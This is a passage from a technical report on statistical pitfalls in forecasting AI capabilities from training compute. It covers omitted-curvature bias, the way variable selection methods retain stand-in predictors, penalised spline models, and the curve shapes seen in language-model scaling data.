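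This loss of power is serious only when the curvature is large compared with the noise. But even when the curvature is relatively small, a large enough sample makes the bias from a stand-in detectable, even if Cov(z*, g) is small.

### How selection methods pass the error on

Selection methods test whether a predictor z improves a model that has only a linear term for compute. If z is correlated with the omitted curvature, it improves that model, so the methods keep it.

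To see how this depends on sample size, return to y = 10c − c², with models spread equally over the five compute levels, and add noise with a standard deviation of 3. Let z now be c² plus enough independent scatter that only half the variance of z* comes from the curve. Although z still has no effect on y, the bias formula gives it a coefficient of −0.5, and including it lowers the residual variance from 11.8 to 10.4.

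| Number of models | Typical size of t-statistic for z | Improvement in fit, n·ln(11.8/10.4) | AIC penalty | BIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 5.2 | 25.3 | 2 | 5.3 |

The t-statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, so a significance test at the 5% level would usually leave z out with 20 models but almost always keep it with 200. Robust standard errors do not solve this, because they leave the coefficient at −0.5.

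Information criteria add a penalty for each extra parameter, which is 2 for the Akaike criterion (AIC) and ln(n) for the Bayesian criterion (BIC). The improvement in fit from adding z grows in proportion to n, so it eventually exceeds either penalty and z is wrongly selected. This takes a larger sample under BIC because its penalty is stricter. If the forecaster included c² as a candidate, both criteria would rank it above z, since it would cut the residual variance to 9.

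The lasso penalises the absolute size of coefficients, which sets weak ones to exactly zero. If it minimises half the average squared error plus λ times the absolute coefficient on z, with no penalty on the other coefficients, it keeps z whenever |Cov(z*, y)| exceeds λ, which in this example means any λ below 2.8. Analysts usually reduce λ as the sample grows, so here too more data makes the stand-in more likely to be selected.

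Theory for the lasso under misspecification counts z, with its coefficient of −0.5, as a correct selection. *The Adaptive and the Thresholded Lasso for Potentially Misspecified Models* (2010) replaces the true nonlinear function with the closest linear combination of the available predictors and defines false positives relative to that combination. This standard is reasonable for predicting new cases from the same population, but a forecaster who expects the link between z and compute to change needs a different one.

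The lasso separates real from spurious predictors under conditions similar to the one for zero bias. *Selection Consistency of Lasso-based Procedures for Misspecified High-Dimensional Binary Model* (2019) derives such results for yes-or-no outcomes, including a case where the predictors have linear regressions on one another. *Flexible Variable Selection in the Presence of Missing Data* (2022) found that selection became harder in simulations where predictors were correlated and the outcome model was wrong.

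Including a squared term among the lasso's candidates helps only if the lasso selects it. *Omitted Variable Bias of Lasso-based Inference Methods* (2019) finds that when the lasso misses relevant controls in a finite sample, estimates based on its selection suffer omitted-variable bias. The lasso might miss a weak c² term among many candidates. If it does, the predictor standing in for that term remains in the model, and the forecaster may believe that the procedure has ruled out curvature.

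A forecaster who replaces every line with a flexible curve can also miss relevant predictors. *Additive Bayesian Variable Selection under Censoring and Misspecification* (2019) found that a selection procedure for survival models had much less power to detect effects entered only as curves than effects split into a linear part and a nonlinear part. This was because the improvement in fit had to outweigh the penalty for all of a curve's parameters at once.

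### Plateaus, thresholds and rising curves

Compute itself can look like a useless predictor if all the models lie on a flat part of the curve. In the logistic example from the previous section, scores are 0.00 and 0.01 at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, and 0.99 and 1.00 at 10²⁷ and 10²⁸. A forecaster with models from only one of these ranges would find almost no slope, and with ordinary measurement error would probably drop compute from the model. Yet increasing compute from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP raises the score by 32 percentage points. We therefore can't infer compute's effect above a threshold from a finding that it doesn't matter below it.

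Curvature without a flat stretch is much less likely to have this effect. With compute as the only predictor, the fitted slope is an average of the curve's local slopes, so it must be positive if the curve rises throughout the data. It can be zero only if the curve is flat or falls somewhere, as 4c − c² does between c = 2 and c = 4. A small positive slope can still go undetected in a noisy sample.

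That guarantee no longer holds when the forecaster adds a second predictor. Suppose y = c² and an irrelevant variable z also equals c². A regression of y on c and z gives z a coefficient of 1 and c a coefficient of 0. Capability depends only on compute and rises steadily with it, but the fitted model attributes all of it to z.

### A simulation with an omitted quadratic confounder

Medical statisticians study the same problem when they estimate treatment effects without a randomised trial. They must adjust for confounders, which are variables that affect both a patient's treatment and the outcome. Schomaker points out that if the square of a confounder also affects both, adjusting only for the linear term removes only part of the confounding.

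Keele and Grieve (2025), in *So Many Choices*, simulated this case. The outcome was Z + X² plus noise, so the true effect of the treatment Z was 1. Z had a variance of 1.5, the confounder X had a variance of 6, and their correlation was 0.5. Over 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each, they compared three regressions:

| Regression | Estimated effect of Z |
|---|---|
| Z only | Biased, too small throughout |
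| Z and X | Biased, on average by somewhat more than with Z only |
| Z and X² | Centred on the true value of 1 |

Adjusting for the confounder in the wrong form was slightly worse than ignoring it. However, the design Keele and Grieve describe cannot produce this result. They say they drew Z and X from a multivariate normal distribution, which makes the average of Z a linear function of X. The bias formula then gives zero bias for the regression on Z and X, whatever the shape of the curve. The actual simulation must have differed from the description, so its results are poor evidence of how large the bias usually is.

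The qualitative claim is still correct. Keele and Grieve based their design on Goff's *The Bias from Misspecification of Control Variables as Linear* (2014), which showed that controlling for a variable linearly can produce more bias than omitting it, or can produce no bias despite the nonlinearity. A small change to the c and c² example confirms the first possibility. Suppose the true relationship is y = 8c − c², which rises and levels off by c = 4, and z = c² again has no effect. Regressing y on z alone gives z a coefficient of 0.84. Adding c as a linear term changes that coefficient to −1, which is further from the true value of zero and has the opposite sign.

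Keele and Grieve also reanalysed real data on 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had received a heart catheter for monitoring. With one method of adjustment, the estimated difference in six-month mortality was 5.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 8.8). They then used a machine-learning model to find interactions, which are products of two patient characteristics, and added these to a regression for the outcome. The estimate fell to 1.7 points (95% interval −1.9 to 5.2). The estimate from a randomised trial was 2.7 points. The missing terms here were interactions rather than curves in a single variable, but including them made a statistically significant effect indistinguishable from zero.

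## How do partly linear models with penalised splines recover the curve, and what do they change?

A forecaster who suspects curvature can add a squared term for compute, but a parabola is a poor match for a curve that levels off or has a threshold. A partly linear model leaves the shape open. It fits a smooth curve to one input and keeps straight-line effects for the other predictors. Wang and Wang (2017), in *Adaptive group bridge estimation for high-dimensional partially linear models*, write it in a form equivalent to

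y = x'β + f(t) + error

In an AI forecast, t would usually be log-compute or release date. The term x'β stands for β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, the straight-line effects of the other predictors. The function f is smooth, but its shape is unknown. If f is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear regression.

### Fitting the curve

A spline consists of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly at points called knots. The usual way to build one is from B-splines, which are bump-shaped functions that each differ from zero over only a few neighbouring intervals. The curve is a weighted sum of these bumps,

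f(t) = δ₁B₁(t) + δ₂B₂(t) + … + δ_L B_L(t)

and changing one coefficient bends the curve only near that bump. Least squares can estimate the coefficients, but the result depends on how many bumps the analyst uses. With too few, the curve cannot follow the true shape, and with too many it follows the noise.

Malsiner‐Walli, Hofmarcher and Grün (2019), in *Semi‐parametric Regression under Model Uncertainty*, describe a solution that Eilers and Marx proposed in 1996. The analyst uses more B-splines than the curve should need and then penalises bends. The number can be very generous: Du, Ma and Liang (2010), in *Penalized Variable Selection Procedure for Cox Models with Semiparametric Relative Risk*, used a rule that gives about 74 knots for 150 observations. The fit minimises

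Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ'β − f(tᵢ))² + λ·Σ(δⱼ − 2δⱼ₋₁ + δⱼ₋₂)²

The first sum is the usual squared error. The second adds up the squared second differences of neighbouring coefficients. A second difference is zero when three neighbouring coefficients lie on a line. With evenly spaced knots, coefficients on a line produce a straight f, so the penalty is zero for a straight line.

The smoothing parameter λ sets how strongly the fit penalises curvature in f. At λ = 0 the fit is ordinary least squares on all the spline basis functions. As λ grows, f shrinks towards the best-fitting straight line, so the log-linear fit is the limiting case of the spline fit.

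The earlier example, y = 10c − c² at c = 0 to 4, shows this shrinkage. The table uses a simple spline made of straight pieces joined at the five data points, so each coefficient is the height of the curve at one point.

| λ | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | Effective number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 15.9 | 20.9 | 24.2 | 4.0 |
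| 1 | 0.9 | 8.5 | 15.2 | 20.5 | 24.9 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 8.1 | 14.2 | 20.1 | 25.8 | 2.1 |
| Infinite | 2 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 2 |

The last column is the sum of how strongly each fitted value responds to its own observation. It falls from five, one for each point, to two, the number of parameters in a line.

The analyst can choose λ by cross-validation. For each candidate value, the analyst leaves out one observation, refits the model, predicts the missing observation, and repeats this for every observation. The analyst can skip the refitting because the prediction error for a left-out point equals (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − hᵢ), where ŷᵢ is the fitted value from all the data and hᵢ is the change in ŷᵢ per unit change in yᵢ. The analyst keeps the λ with the smallest total squared prediction error.

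A Bayesian analyst gets λ from a prior instead. As Malsiner‐Walli and colleagues note, the penalised fit is equivalent to a Bayesian regression with a normal prior on the spline coefficients. If the second differences have prior variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², then λ = σ²/τ², so noisier data give a smoother curve. The analyst can also put a prior on τ² and estimate it with the other parameters.

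### What happens to the other coefficients

In a log-linear fit, the coefficient on a second predictor z depends on z*, the part of z that remains after removing a linear trend in compute. This coefficient is biased if z* is correlated with the omitted nonlinear term. With a fully flexible curve f, the coefficient depends only on how z varies around its average at each level of compute. That variation is uncorrelated with any function of compute, so the bias disappears whatever the curve's true shape.

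In the previous section's selection example, z was c² plus scatter and had no effect on y, but the linear regression gave it a coefficient of −0.5. With a fully flexible curve in c, the coefficient averages zero. However, its standard error with 200 models rises from 0.096 to 0.127, because half of the variation in z* came from the curve and no longer helps estimate the coefficient.

Penalising the curve brings some of the bias back. The penalty applies to bends in f but not to the coefficient on z, so part of the bend is fitted through z instead. In the same example, the noise variance is 9 and the true curve's squared second differences are 4, which suggests λ = 9/4. With that λ, the coefficient on z averages about −0.3 with 20 models, −0.15 with 50 and −0.04 with 200. More data therefore shrinks the bias towards zero, unlike in the log-linear fit.

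The method fails completely if z has no variation independent of compute. Suppose z equals c² exactly. A coefficient of −1 on z and a straight line for f then fit the data perfectly with no penalty, so the penalised fit gives this solution for any λ above zero, exactly reproducing the mistaken regression. An analyst can check for this problem by fitting a smooth curve to z as a function of compute and measuring how much variation remains.

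### Selecting the linear and nonlinear parts separately

Forecasters often don't know which predictors have curved effects. Malsiner‐Walli and colleagues therefore give every continuous predictor its own curve and split that curve in two:

fₖ(xₖ) = βₖ·xₖ + Zₖδₖ

The columns of Zₖ combine the B-splines so that each column has zero average and no linear trend over the data. The second part is therefore the omitted nonlinear term g for that predictor. A selection method can keep or drop each part separately, so a predictor can have no effect, a straight-line effect, a purely nonlinear effect, or a combination of the two. The study of survival models in the previous section found that testing the whole curve at once has less power.

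The smoothing penalty cannot do this selection by itself. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* notes that a very large λ turns a curve into a straight line but leaves that line in the model. Marra and Wood add a second penalty on the linear part, so that the whole term can shrink to zero. The same review cautions that p-values for smooth terms are only approximate, because the analyst estimates the smoothness from the same data.

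Malsiner‐Walli and colleagues select parts with a spike-and-slab prior, which draws the coefficients of each part either from a narrow distribution around zero (the spike), which amounts to leaving the part out, or from a wide one (the slab). With 35 predictors there are 70 parts and about 10²¹ possible combinations, too many to try them all. A sampling algorithm instead moves through many combinations and visits the better-supported ones more often. The share of visits that include a part is its posterior inclusion probability.

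If only t needs a curve, the analyst can instead add a penalty on the straight-line coefficients β to the criterion above. One choice is the lasso. Another is the smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD), which treats large coefficients differently. For a coefficient of size b and a tuning constant θ, the SCAD penalty rises with b at the rate

- θ, for b up to θ
- (3.7θ − b)/2.7, for b between θ and 3.7θ
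- 0, for b above 3.7θ

The usual recommendation is 3.7, which *Penalized G-estimation for effect modifier selection in a structural nested mean model* also cites. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated and on a common scale, and θ = 1. The lasso and SCAD both set a least-squares coefficient of 0.8 to zero. The lasso reduces a coefficient of 5 to 4, while SCAD leaves it at 5.

Du and colleagues fit a model with both penalties by alternating between them. They start from a rough estimate of β, hold it fixed and fit the curve with the smoothing penalty. They then hold the curve fixed and re-estimate β with the SCAD penalty. They repeat the two steps until the estimates stop changing, usually after a few rounds.

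Xie and Huang (2009), in *SCAD-Penalized Regression in High-Dimensional Partially Linear Models*, proved that combining the SCAD penalty with a spline selects the right linear predictors in large samples, even when the number of candidates grows with the sample. *Sparse and Efficient Estimation for Partial Spline Models with Increasing Dimension* (2013) develops a similar approach with smoothing splines. Such results assume that the analyst has used the spline for the predictor whose effect is nonlinear. If a predictor with a nonlinear effect is entered linearly, the model has the same problems as the log-linear fit.

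### A simulation where the straight line hides real predictors

Malsiner‐Walli and colleagues tested their method on simulated data sets of 50 observations and 35 covariates. In the nonlinear setting, the outcome was

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 1.5·x₆² + noise

and the other 29 covariates had no effect. In the linear setting, they left out the x₆ term. They generated 100 data sets for each setting, with covariates that were either uncorrelated or had correlations of 0.5.

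They compared the full spline model with two methods that allowed only straight-line effects. One was standard Bayesian model averaging, which averages many regressions, weighting each in proportion to its support. The other was a version of the spike-and-slab method without curves. Each cell below gives the median number of true predictors the method found, followed by its median prediction error.

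| Setting | Bayesian model averaging, linear | Spike-and-slab, linear | Spike-and-slab with splines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, uncorrelated | 1 of 6; 0.63 | 2 of 6; 0.56 | 6 of 6; 0.12 |
| Nonlinear, correlated | 4 of 6; 0.37 | 4 of 6; 0.39 | 6 of 6; 0.15 |
| Linear, uncorrelated | 5 of 5; 0.21 | 5 of 5; 0.21 | 5 of 5; 0.23 |
| Linear, correlated | 5 of 5; 0.23 | 5 of 5; 0.23 | 5 of 5; 0.25 |

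The error is the mean squared error on a standardised outcome, so always guessing the average would score about 1.

In the uncorrelated nonlinear setting, the linear methods missed x₆ and most of the five predictors with linear effects. The omitted curve had a variance of 4.5 and the noise had a variance of 1, so leaving out the curve multiplied the unexplained variance by 5.5 and cut the other predictors' t-statistics by more than half. Power was already limited, with 35 candidate predictors and only 50 observations.

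The best possible linear model would have an error of about 0.52 in this setting, because the curve accounts for 43% of the outcome's variance and the noise for another 10%. The linear methods' errors of 0.63 and 0.56 were not far above that minimum. The spline model's error of 0.12 was close to the 0.10 that noise alone would cause.

The linear methods did better with correlated covariates because the five linear effects then reinforced one another. This reduced the curve's share of the variance to about a fifth, so omitting the curve did less damage.

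The spline model included roughly three unnecessary terms, with an average model size of about nine in the nonlinear settings and about eight in the linear ones. In the linear settings, the linear spike-and-slab method selected smaller models, averaging 6.4. The spline model's prediction error there was only slightly higher, at 0.23 compared with 0.21.

This simulation shows a loss of power but does not test whether curvature makes irrelevant predictors look important. The covariates were jointly normal, so no other covariate could stand in for x₆², and Brannath and Scharpenberg's result implies that the bias from omitted curvature is exactly zero. The simulation also does not test extrapolation, because Malsiner‐Walli and colleagues scored predictions on new outcomes at the same covariate values they had used for fitting.

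### House prices and economic growth

In real data, predictors can lose their importance once others are modelled with curves. Malsiner‐Walli and colleagues reanalysed a well-known data set on median house prices in 506 areas of Boston, with 13 covariates. Three covariates that had looked important lost most of their support in the spline model.

| Covariate | Inclusion probability, Bayesian model averaging | Inclusion probability, linear spike-and-slab | Spline model, linear part | Spline model, nonlinear part |
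|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land zoned for large lots | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Measure of the Black share of the population | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Bordering the Charles River | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.22 | None (yes-or-no variable) |

The strongest curves had the shapes that matter for AI forecasts. Prices rose steeply with the number of rooms only between about seven and eight rooms, and nitric oxide pollution lowered prices only above a certain level. The effect of the percentage of lower-status residents levelled off, with prices falling steeply at low percentages and more gently at higher ones.

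These results would be expected if the three covariates had been acting as proxies for curvature, but they do not prove it, because nobody knows the true model of Boston house prices. But the spline model also did better on the deviance information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises complexity (lower is better). It scored 725, compared with 782 for Bayesian model averaging and 884 for the linear spike-and-slab method.

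Splines helped less with two data sets on economic growth. In the first, with 72 countries and 41 possible determinants, the spline model mostly confirmed the linear results and fitted much worse than Bayesian model averaging, scoring 167 compared with 99 (lower is better). In the second, with 88 countries and 67 possible determinants, the nonlinear part of population density had an inclusion probability of 0.78, the highest of any term in the spline model, while the linear part had a probability of almost zero.

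Part of that curve depended on a single country at the end of the range, which Malsiner‐Walli and colleagues saw in their plots of the fitted curves. They warn that one outlier can produce an apparent nonlinear effect, although it can also distort a straight line, and they advise care in interpreting nonlinear effects. The same caution applies to a set of AI models that includes one unusually large model.

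### How much a wrong shape costs when the predictors are right

Du and colleagues separated the problem of choosing a shape from the problem of choosing predictors. They worked with the Cox model, which medical statisticians use for the time until an event such as reinfection. The model describes the hazard, which is the rate at which the event happens to people who have not yet had it. In their version,

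hazard = baseline × exp(β'U + η(W))

where U holds the predictors with straight-line effects and η is a smooth curve in W.

They simulated eight candidates for U, of which three had an effect, and drew W uniformly between 0 and 1. They used two true curves for η, one with a hump and one that falls and then partly recovers. For each curve, they generated 1,000 data sets of 150 observations and another 1,000 of 500 observations.

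The benchmark was an "oracle" fit that was given the relevant predictors and the exact form of η, so only three coefficients had to be estimated. Du and colleagues report the oracle's error divided by each method's error. The table shows the inverse, each method's error divided by the oracle's.

| Method | Hump, n = 150 | Hump, n = 500 | Fall and recovery, n = 150 | Fall and recovery, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
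| Right predictors, straight line in W | 6.0 | 17.9 | 6.0 | 17.5 |
| Right predictors, spline in W | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Spline in W, SCAD selects predictors | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Spline in W, adaptive lasso selects predictors | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The straight line's error relative to the oracle's tripled between the two sample sizes because the oracle improved. The larger sample was 3.3 times the size of the smaller one, so the oracle's error should shrink by roughly that factor, while the error from fitting the wrong shape stays about the same.

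Having to select the predictors worsened the results much less than using the wrong shape did. With SCAD, the method found all three real predictors in nearly every data set, but it often added irrelevant ones. It chose exactly the right set in only 43–48% of data sets at n = 150 and 51–53% at n = 500.

Du and colleagues gave the straight-line method the correct predictors, so its poor results reflect only errors in estimation. They did not combine a straight line in W with automatic selection, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether fitting the wrong shape would have led to selecting the wrong predictors.

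They also fitted a curve for an irrelevant second variable and checked whether their selection rule would remove it. With the fall-and-recovery curve, the rule wrongly kept that variable in 30% of data sets at n = 150 and in 6% at n = 500. Flexible curves can therefore also create false positives in small samples.

### Comparisons by analysts with no method to promote

Researchers who propose a method usually also design the test for it. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* (Ullmann, Heinze and colleagues, 2024) is a protocol for a more neutral comparison, published before the comparison was run. It specifies 20 variables, half of them irrelevant, with distributions and correlations from a US health survey. In seven settings, the continuous predictors have quadratic, log-quadratic, exponential or sigmoid effects, but every selection method fits straight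 lines. For linear regression, sample sizes range from 100 to 6,400.

A curved effect has no true straight-line coefficient, so Ullmann and colleagues defined two targets for the estimates. One is the coefficient of the best linear approximation to the whole model. The other is the average local slope of each curve, weighted by how common each predictor value is. The survey variables are skewed and correlated, so one predictor can stand in for another's curvature.

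The protocol contains no results, but a related comparison with a shared author does. *Variable selection for clinical prediction models in low-dimensional data* (Vey, Heinze and Kieser, 2026) simulated eight real predictors and seven irrelevant variables, with 100 to 1,000 observations. The second most important predictor, x₃, had a quadratic effect. In the two most complex settings, an irrelevant variable, x₁₃, was nonlinearly related to x₃.

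The linear methods often selected x₁₃ and missed x₃, including when Vey and colleagues limited each model to four variables. In a model with the correct curve for x₃, x₁₃ had no effect. This is direct evidence that leaving out one variable's curve can make another variable falsely appear important, an effect the Malsiner‐Walli simulation could not produce.

Choosing the wrong variable did not necessarily harm prediction. In the complex settings with large samples and little noise, linear models built by variable selection predicted better than linear models restricted to the eight real predictors, because the stand-in supplied curvature that the restricted models lacked. Vey and colleagues tested predictions on new cases from the same population, where the link between x₁₃ and x₃ still held.

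Linear regression with stepwise selection, which adds and removes variables one at a time, also did better overall than expected for a model with the wrong form. It was among the best of the six competing methods at keeping real predictors and dropping irrelevant ones, including in some nonlinear settings. Two selection methods for random forests, which average many decision trees and assume no particular shape, did about as well in the complex settings.

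A method that chooses each curve from a fixed set of powers and logarithms had the best balance. Vey and colleagues treated it as a benchmark instead of a competitor because the set included some of the true shapes. They did not test penalised splines, so their results support modelling the curve in general but do not show how well splines would perform.

In real data on blood loss in 779 liver transplants, the cross-validated prediction error was only slightly lower with a set of candidate curves (0.824) than with stepwise linear regression (0.831).

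### How closely these tests resemble AI data

| Test | Observations | Candidate predictors | True curve | Could another predictor stand in for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malsiner‐Walli and colleagues, simulation | 50 | 35 | Parabola with no overall slope | No |
| Malsiner‐Walli and colleagues, Boston | 506 | 13 | Unknown; fits show thresholds and levelling off | Probably |
| Du and colleagues | 150 or 500 | 9 | Hump, or fall and recovery | No |
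| Vey and colleagues, complex settings | 100 to 1,000 | 15 | Several, including a parabola | Yes |

The Malsiner‐Walli simulation comes closest to AI data in sample size, but a straight line fits its curve unusually badly. The best line through −1.5·x₆² is flat, so a linear method finds no effect. A line is similarly unsuited to the hump in Du and colleagues' simulation. Capability, by contrast, usually rises with compute, and a line captures most of that rise even if the curve levels off. The error ratios from both simulations are therefore a poor guide to how much a forecaster would gain from adding a spline in log-compute.

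The link between x₁₃ and x₃ is a better model of the selection problem in AI, because release date, parameter count and benchmark scores all vary with compute, and any of them could follow a curve that resembles the omitted one. The curves in the Boston housing data have more realistic shapes, but few AI data sets are as large as its 506 observations.

Small samples are the main obstacle to using these methods on AI data. Ullmann and colleagues plan to test the recommendation to avoid data-driven selection when there are ten or fewer observations per candidate term, including any terms the analyst constructs. Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models, so even two candidate terms would leave only six observations per term. A smoothing penalty reduces the effective number of parameters, but 12 points give little information about how large that penalty should be.

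AI models also come in families that share training data and methods, whereas the simulations drew every observation independently. If the largest models all belong to one family, a spline can fit that family's peculiarities and make them look like an effect of scale.

When two predictors are strongly correlated, fitting the correct curve may still not show which matters more. If release date and log-compute have a correlation of 0.95, only about 10% of the variation in date is left after removing a line in compute. The standard error for date is then more than three times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. Removing a curve instead of a line leaves even less variation. A partly linear model may therefore show that a log-linear fit had no good basis for ranking the two predictors, without providing a reliable ranking itself.

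## What curve shapes have been found in AI scaling data?

A spline fitted to only a dozen models cannot reliably recover the shape of a curve, so a forecaster often has to assume one. Larger experiments show which shapes are plausible. Most show curvature in raw scores or losses, and the plot straightens only after the analyst subtracts a floor or rescales the outcome. The shape depends mainly on what the researchers measured.

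### Pretraining loss: a power law above a floor

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The standard formula for its loss is the power law introduced earlier, L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where the floor L∞ represents the unpredictability of the text itself.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits loss against model size with and without the floor, using six models from the open Pythia family, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Omitting the floor nearly halved the estimated exponent and raised the mean squared error almost tenfold.

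The reason is that the slope of log L against log C equals −α·(L − L∞)/L. As the excess over the floor becomes a smaller share of the loss, the slope shrinks towards zero. The same work refitted data from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, which varied both the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and obtained

L = 1.82 + 478/N^0.347 + 2144/D^0.367

If a developer splits each compute budget C optimally between parameters N and data D, with C ≈ 6ND, this becomes L ≈ 1.82 + 2730·C^(−0.1785). The table shows values from this formula.

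| Compute (FLOP) | Excess over the floor | Total loss | Slope of log total loss against log compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.67 | 3.49 | −0.086 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.73 | 2.55 | −0.051 |
| 10²² | 0.32 | 2.14 | −0.027 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.14 | 1.96 | −0.013 |

The excess loss above the floor is an exact power law, but the log-log slope of the total loss falls by a factor of more than six. Subtracting the floor straightens the plot only if the estimate of the floor is accurate. An estimate 0.05 too high would make the calculated excess 3% too small at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 35% too small at 10²⁴.

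Fitting does not estimate the error floor reliably. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) fits the formula to curves whose true floor is zero, and the fitted floor accounts for anywhere from 1% to 98% of the error, depending on the curve's shape. A fitted floor can therefore result from curvature that has some other cause.

A power law with a floor fits very well when researchers control the data. In an experiment in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, small models learned sequences generated from word-pair frequencies. The power law's squared error was about 56 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve when model size varied, and about 390 times smaller when the amount of data varied.

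The formula fits the Chinchilla data less well. Fitting a separate curve in D for each model size cut the squared error from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.8 × 10⁻⁴. The exponents of these curves mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, compared with the single exponent of 0.367 in the original fit. The separate curves have many more parameters, so some improvement was inevitable. But flexible regressions with no assumed formula also nearly halved the error on runs held out at random.

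Other recent work adds curvature terms for training runs that the standard formula fits poorly. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) adds a squared term for runs whose balance of data and parameters is far from optimal. Removing that term from a fit to 671 runs raised the sum of squared residuals from 0.061 to 0.273. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) adds a term because, in some groups of runs, the residuals from the standard formula curve clearly with model size.

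### Benchmark accuracy: a sigmoid with a floor and a ceiling

A benchmark score has limits at both ends. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets about 25%, and no model can exceed 100%, or somewhat less if the answer key contains mistakes. The usual curve is

score = F + (A − F) / (1 + exp(−k·(x − x₀)))

where x is log₁₀ of compute, F the guessing floor, A the ceiling, x₀ the midpoint of the rise and k its steepness.

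Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) was an early test of the S-curve, or sigmoid. It covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, on two broad collections of tasks, BIG-Bench and MMLU. Overall performance followed the curve fairly smoothly. A sigmoid fitted to smaller models predicted the performance of larger ones, across one order of magnitude of compute, with a mean absolute error of 6 percentage points.

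Individual tasks were less regular. The error was below 10% for more than half of them and much larger for a few. Averaging explains part of the difference, because the average over many tasks rises smoothly even if each task has a threshold at a different level of compute.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used far more data, covering about 7,000 models and six benchmarks. They fitted the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute, which approximates the best result developers achieve with that compute. They compared the sigmoid with a more flexible spline that could only rise with compute, measuring error with pinball loss, which suits percentiles and for which lower values are better.

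| Curve | Error on the models used for fitting (×1000) | Error on models from the next period (×1000) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, ignoring compute | 5.35 | 6.23 |
| Separate constant for each compute range | 4.01 | 5.00 |
| Rising spline | 4.00 | 4.92 |
| Sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 |

The spline captured almost no structure that the sigmoid had missed. This is good evidence for the sigmoid, but only within the observed range, because Zhang and colleagues scored the later models only at compute levels that the earlier ones had also reached. On difficult mathematics problems, the whole curve moved upwards over time, which no function of pretraining compute alone can represent.

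A different formula turns the S-shape into a straight line. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, model accuracy Q as

−log(Q) = A / C^α

so that −log(Q) is a straight line in compute on log-log axes. Solving for Q gives exp(−A·C^(−α)), the lopsided sigmoid that Fogelson and colleagues derived from errors on individual tokens. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

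They fitted this line to 12 benchmarks, using models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. On held-out models with up to 6.7 times more compute, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. However, they excluded models that scored within five points of random guessing, so the result does not cover the bottom of the curve.

### Finding the curve when small models score near zero

If all of a forecaster's models score no better than guessing, the forecaster has almost no information about when scores will rise. A penalised spline cannot help, because it would also be nearly flat. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) address this by making the benchmark easier in small steps. They show the model part of a worked solution, either its opening or a version with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token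 the tested model writes.

They then fit one curve to all the scores, with and without hints:

score = max(F, S₀ + (A − S₀)·σ(β₁x + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ is the logistic function, H is the amount of help, and S₀ and A are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid. The "max" keeps the score at F until the sigmoid rises above it, so the curve has a threshold and later levels off. Compute and hints are added in the same sum, so one unit of H has the same effect as β₂/β₁ tenfold increases in compute. Testing a small model with hints therefore shows the part of the curve that a larger model would reach without them.

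The clearest results come from Delphi, a series of models trained with the same recipe at 12 compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, every model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the largest model scored 25.9%. When the hints came from a stronger model, the floored sigmoid fitted all the scores, hinted and unhinted, with a mean absolute error of 1.7 points. With the other two kinds of hint, across several model families and benchmarks, the errors were 3.1 and 3.3 points.

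The hinted curve, fitted only to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the unhinted scores was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. In another model family, an ordinary sigmoid fitted to two small models predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%. Both predictions failed because scores near the floor barely constrain the curve's steepness or midpoint.

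The method requires careful measurement. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies of the smaller Delphi models with different random seeds and averaged the scores. When they used only the original copies, the mean forecasting error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Delphi was also the only one of their five model families designed for studying scale.

### Curves with several bends

Some measures bend more than once, or get worse before they improve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly:

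y = a + b·C^(−c₀) · Π [1 + (C/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

The symbol Π means that the bracketed terms for breaks i = 1 to n are multiplied together. The formula works for other inputs too, such as model size or the amount of data. Its constants have these meanings:

- a is the limit that y approaches with unlimited compute, and b sets the height of the curve.
- c₀ sets the first slope, which is −c₀ when y − a is plotted against C on log-log axes.
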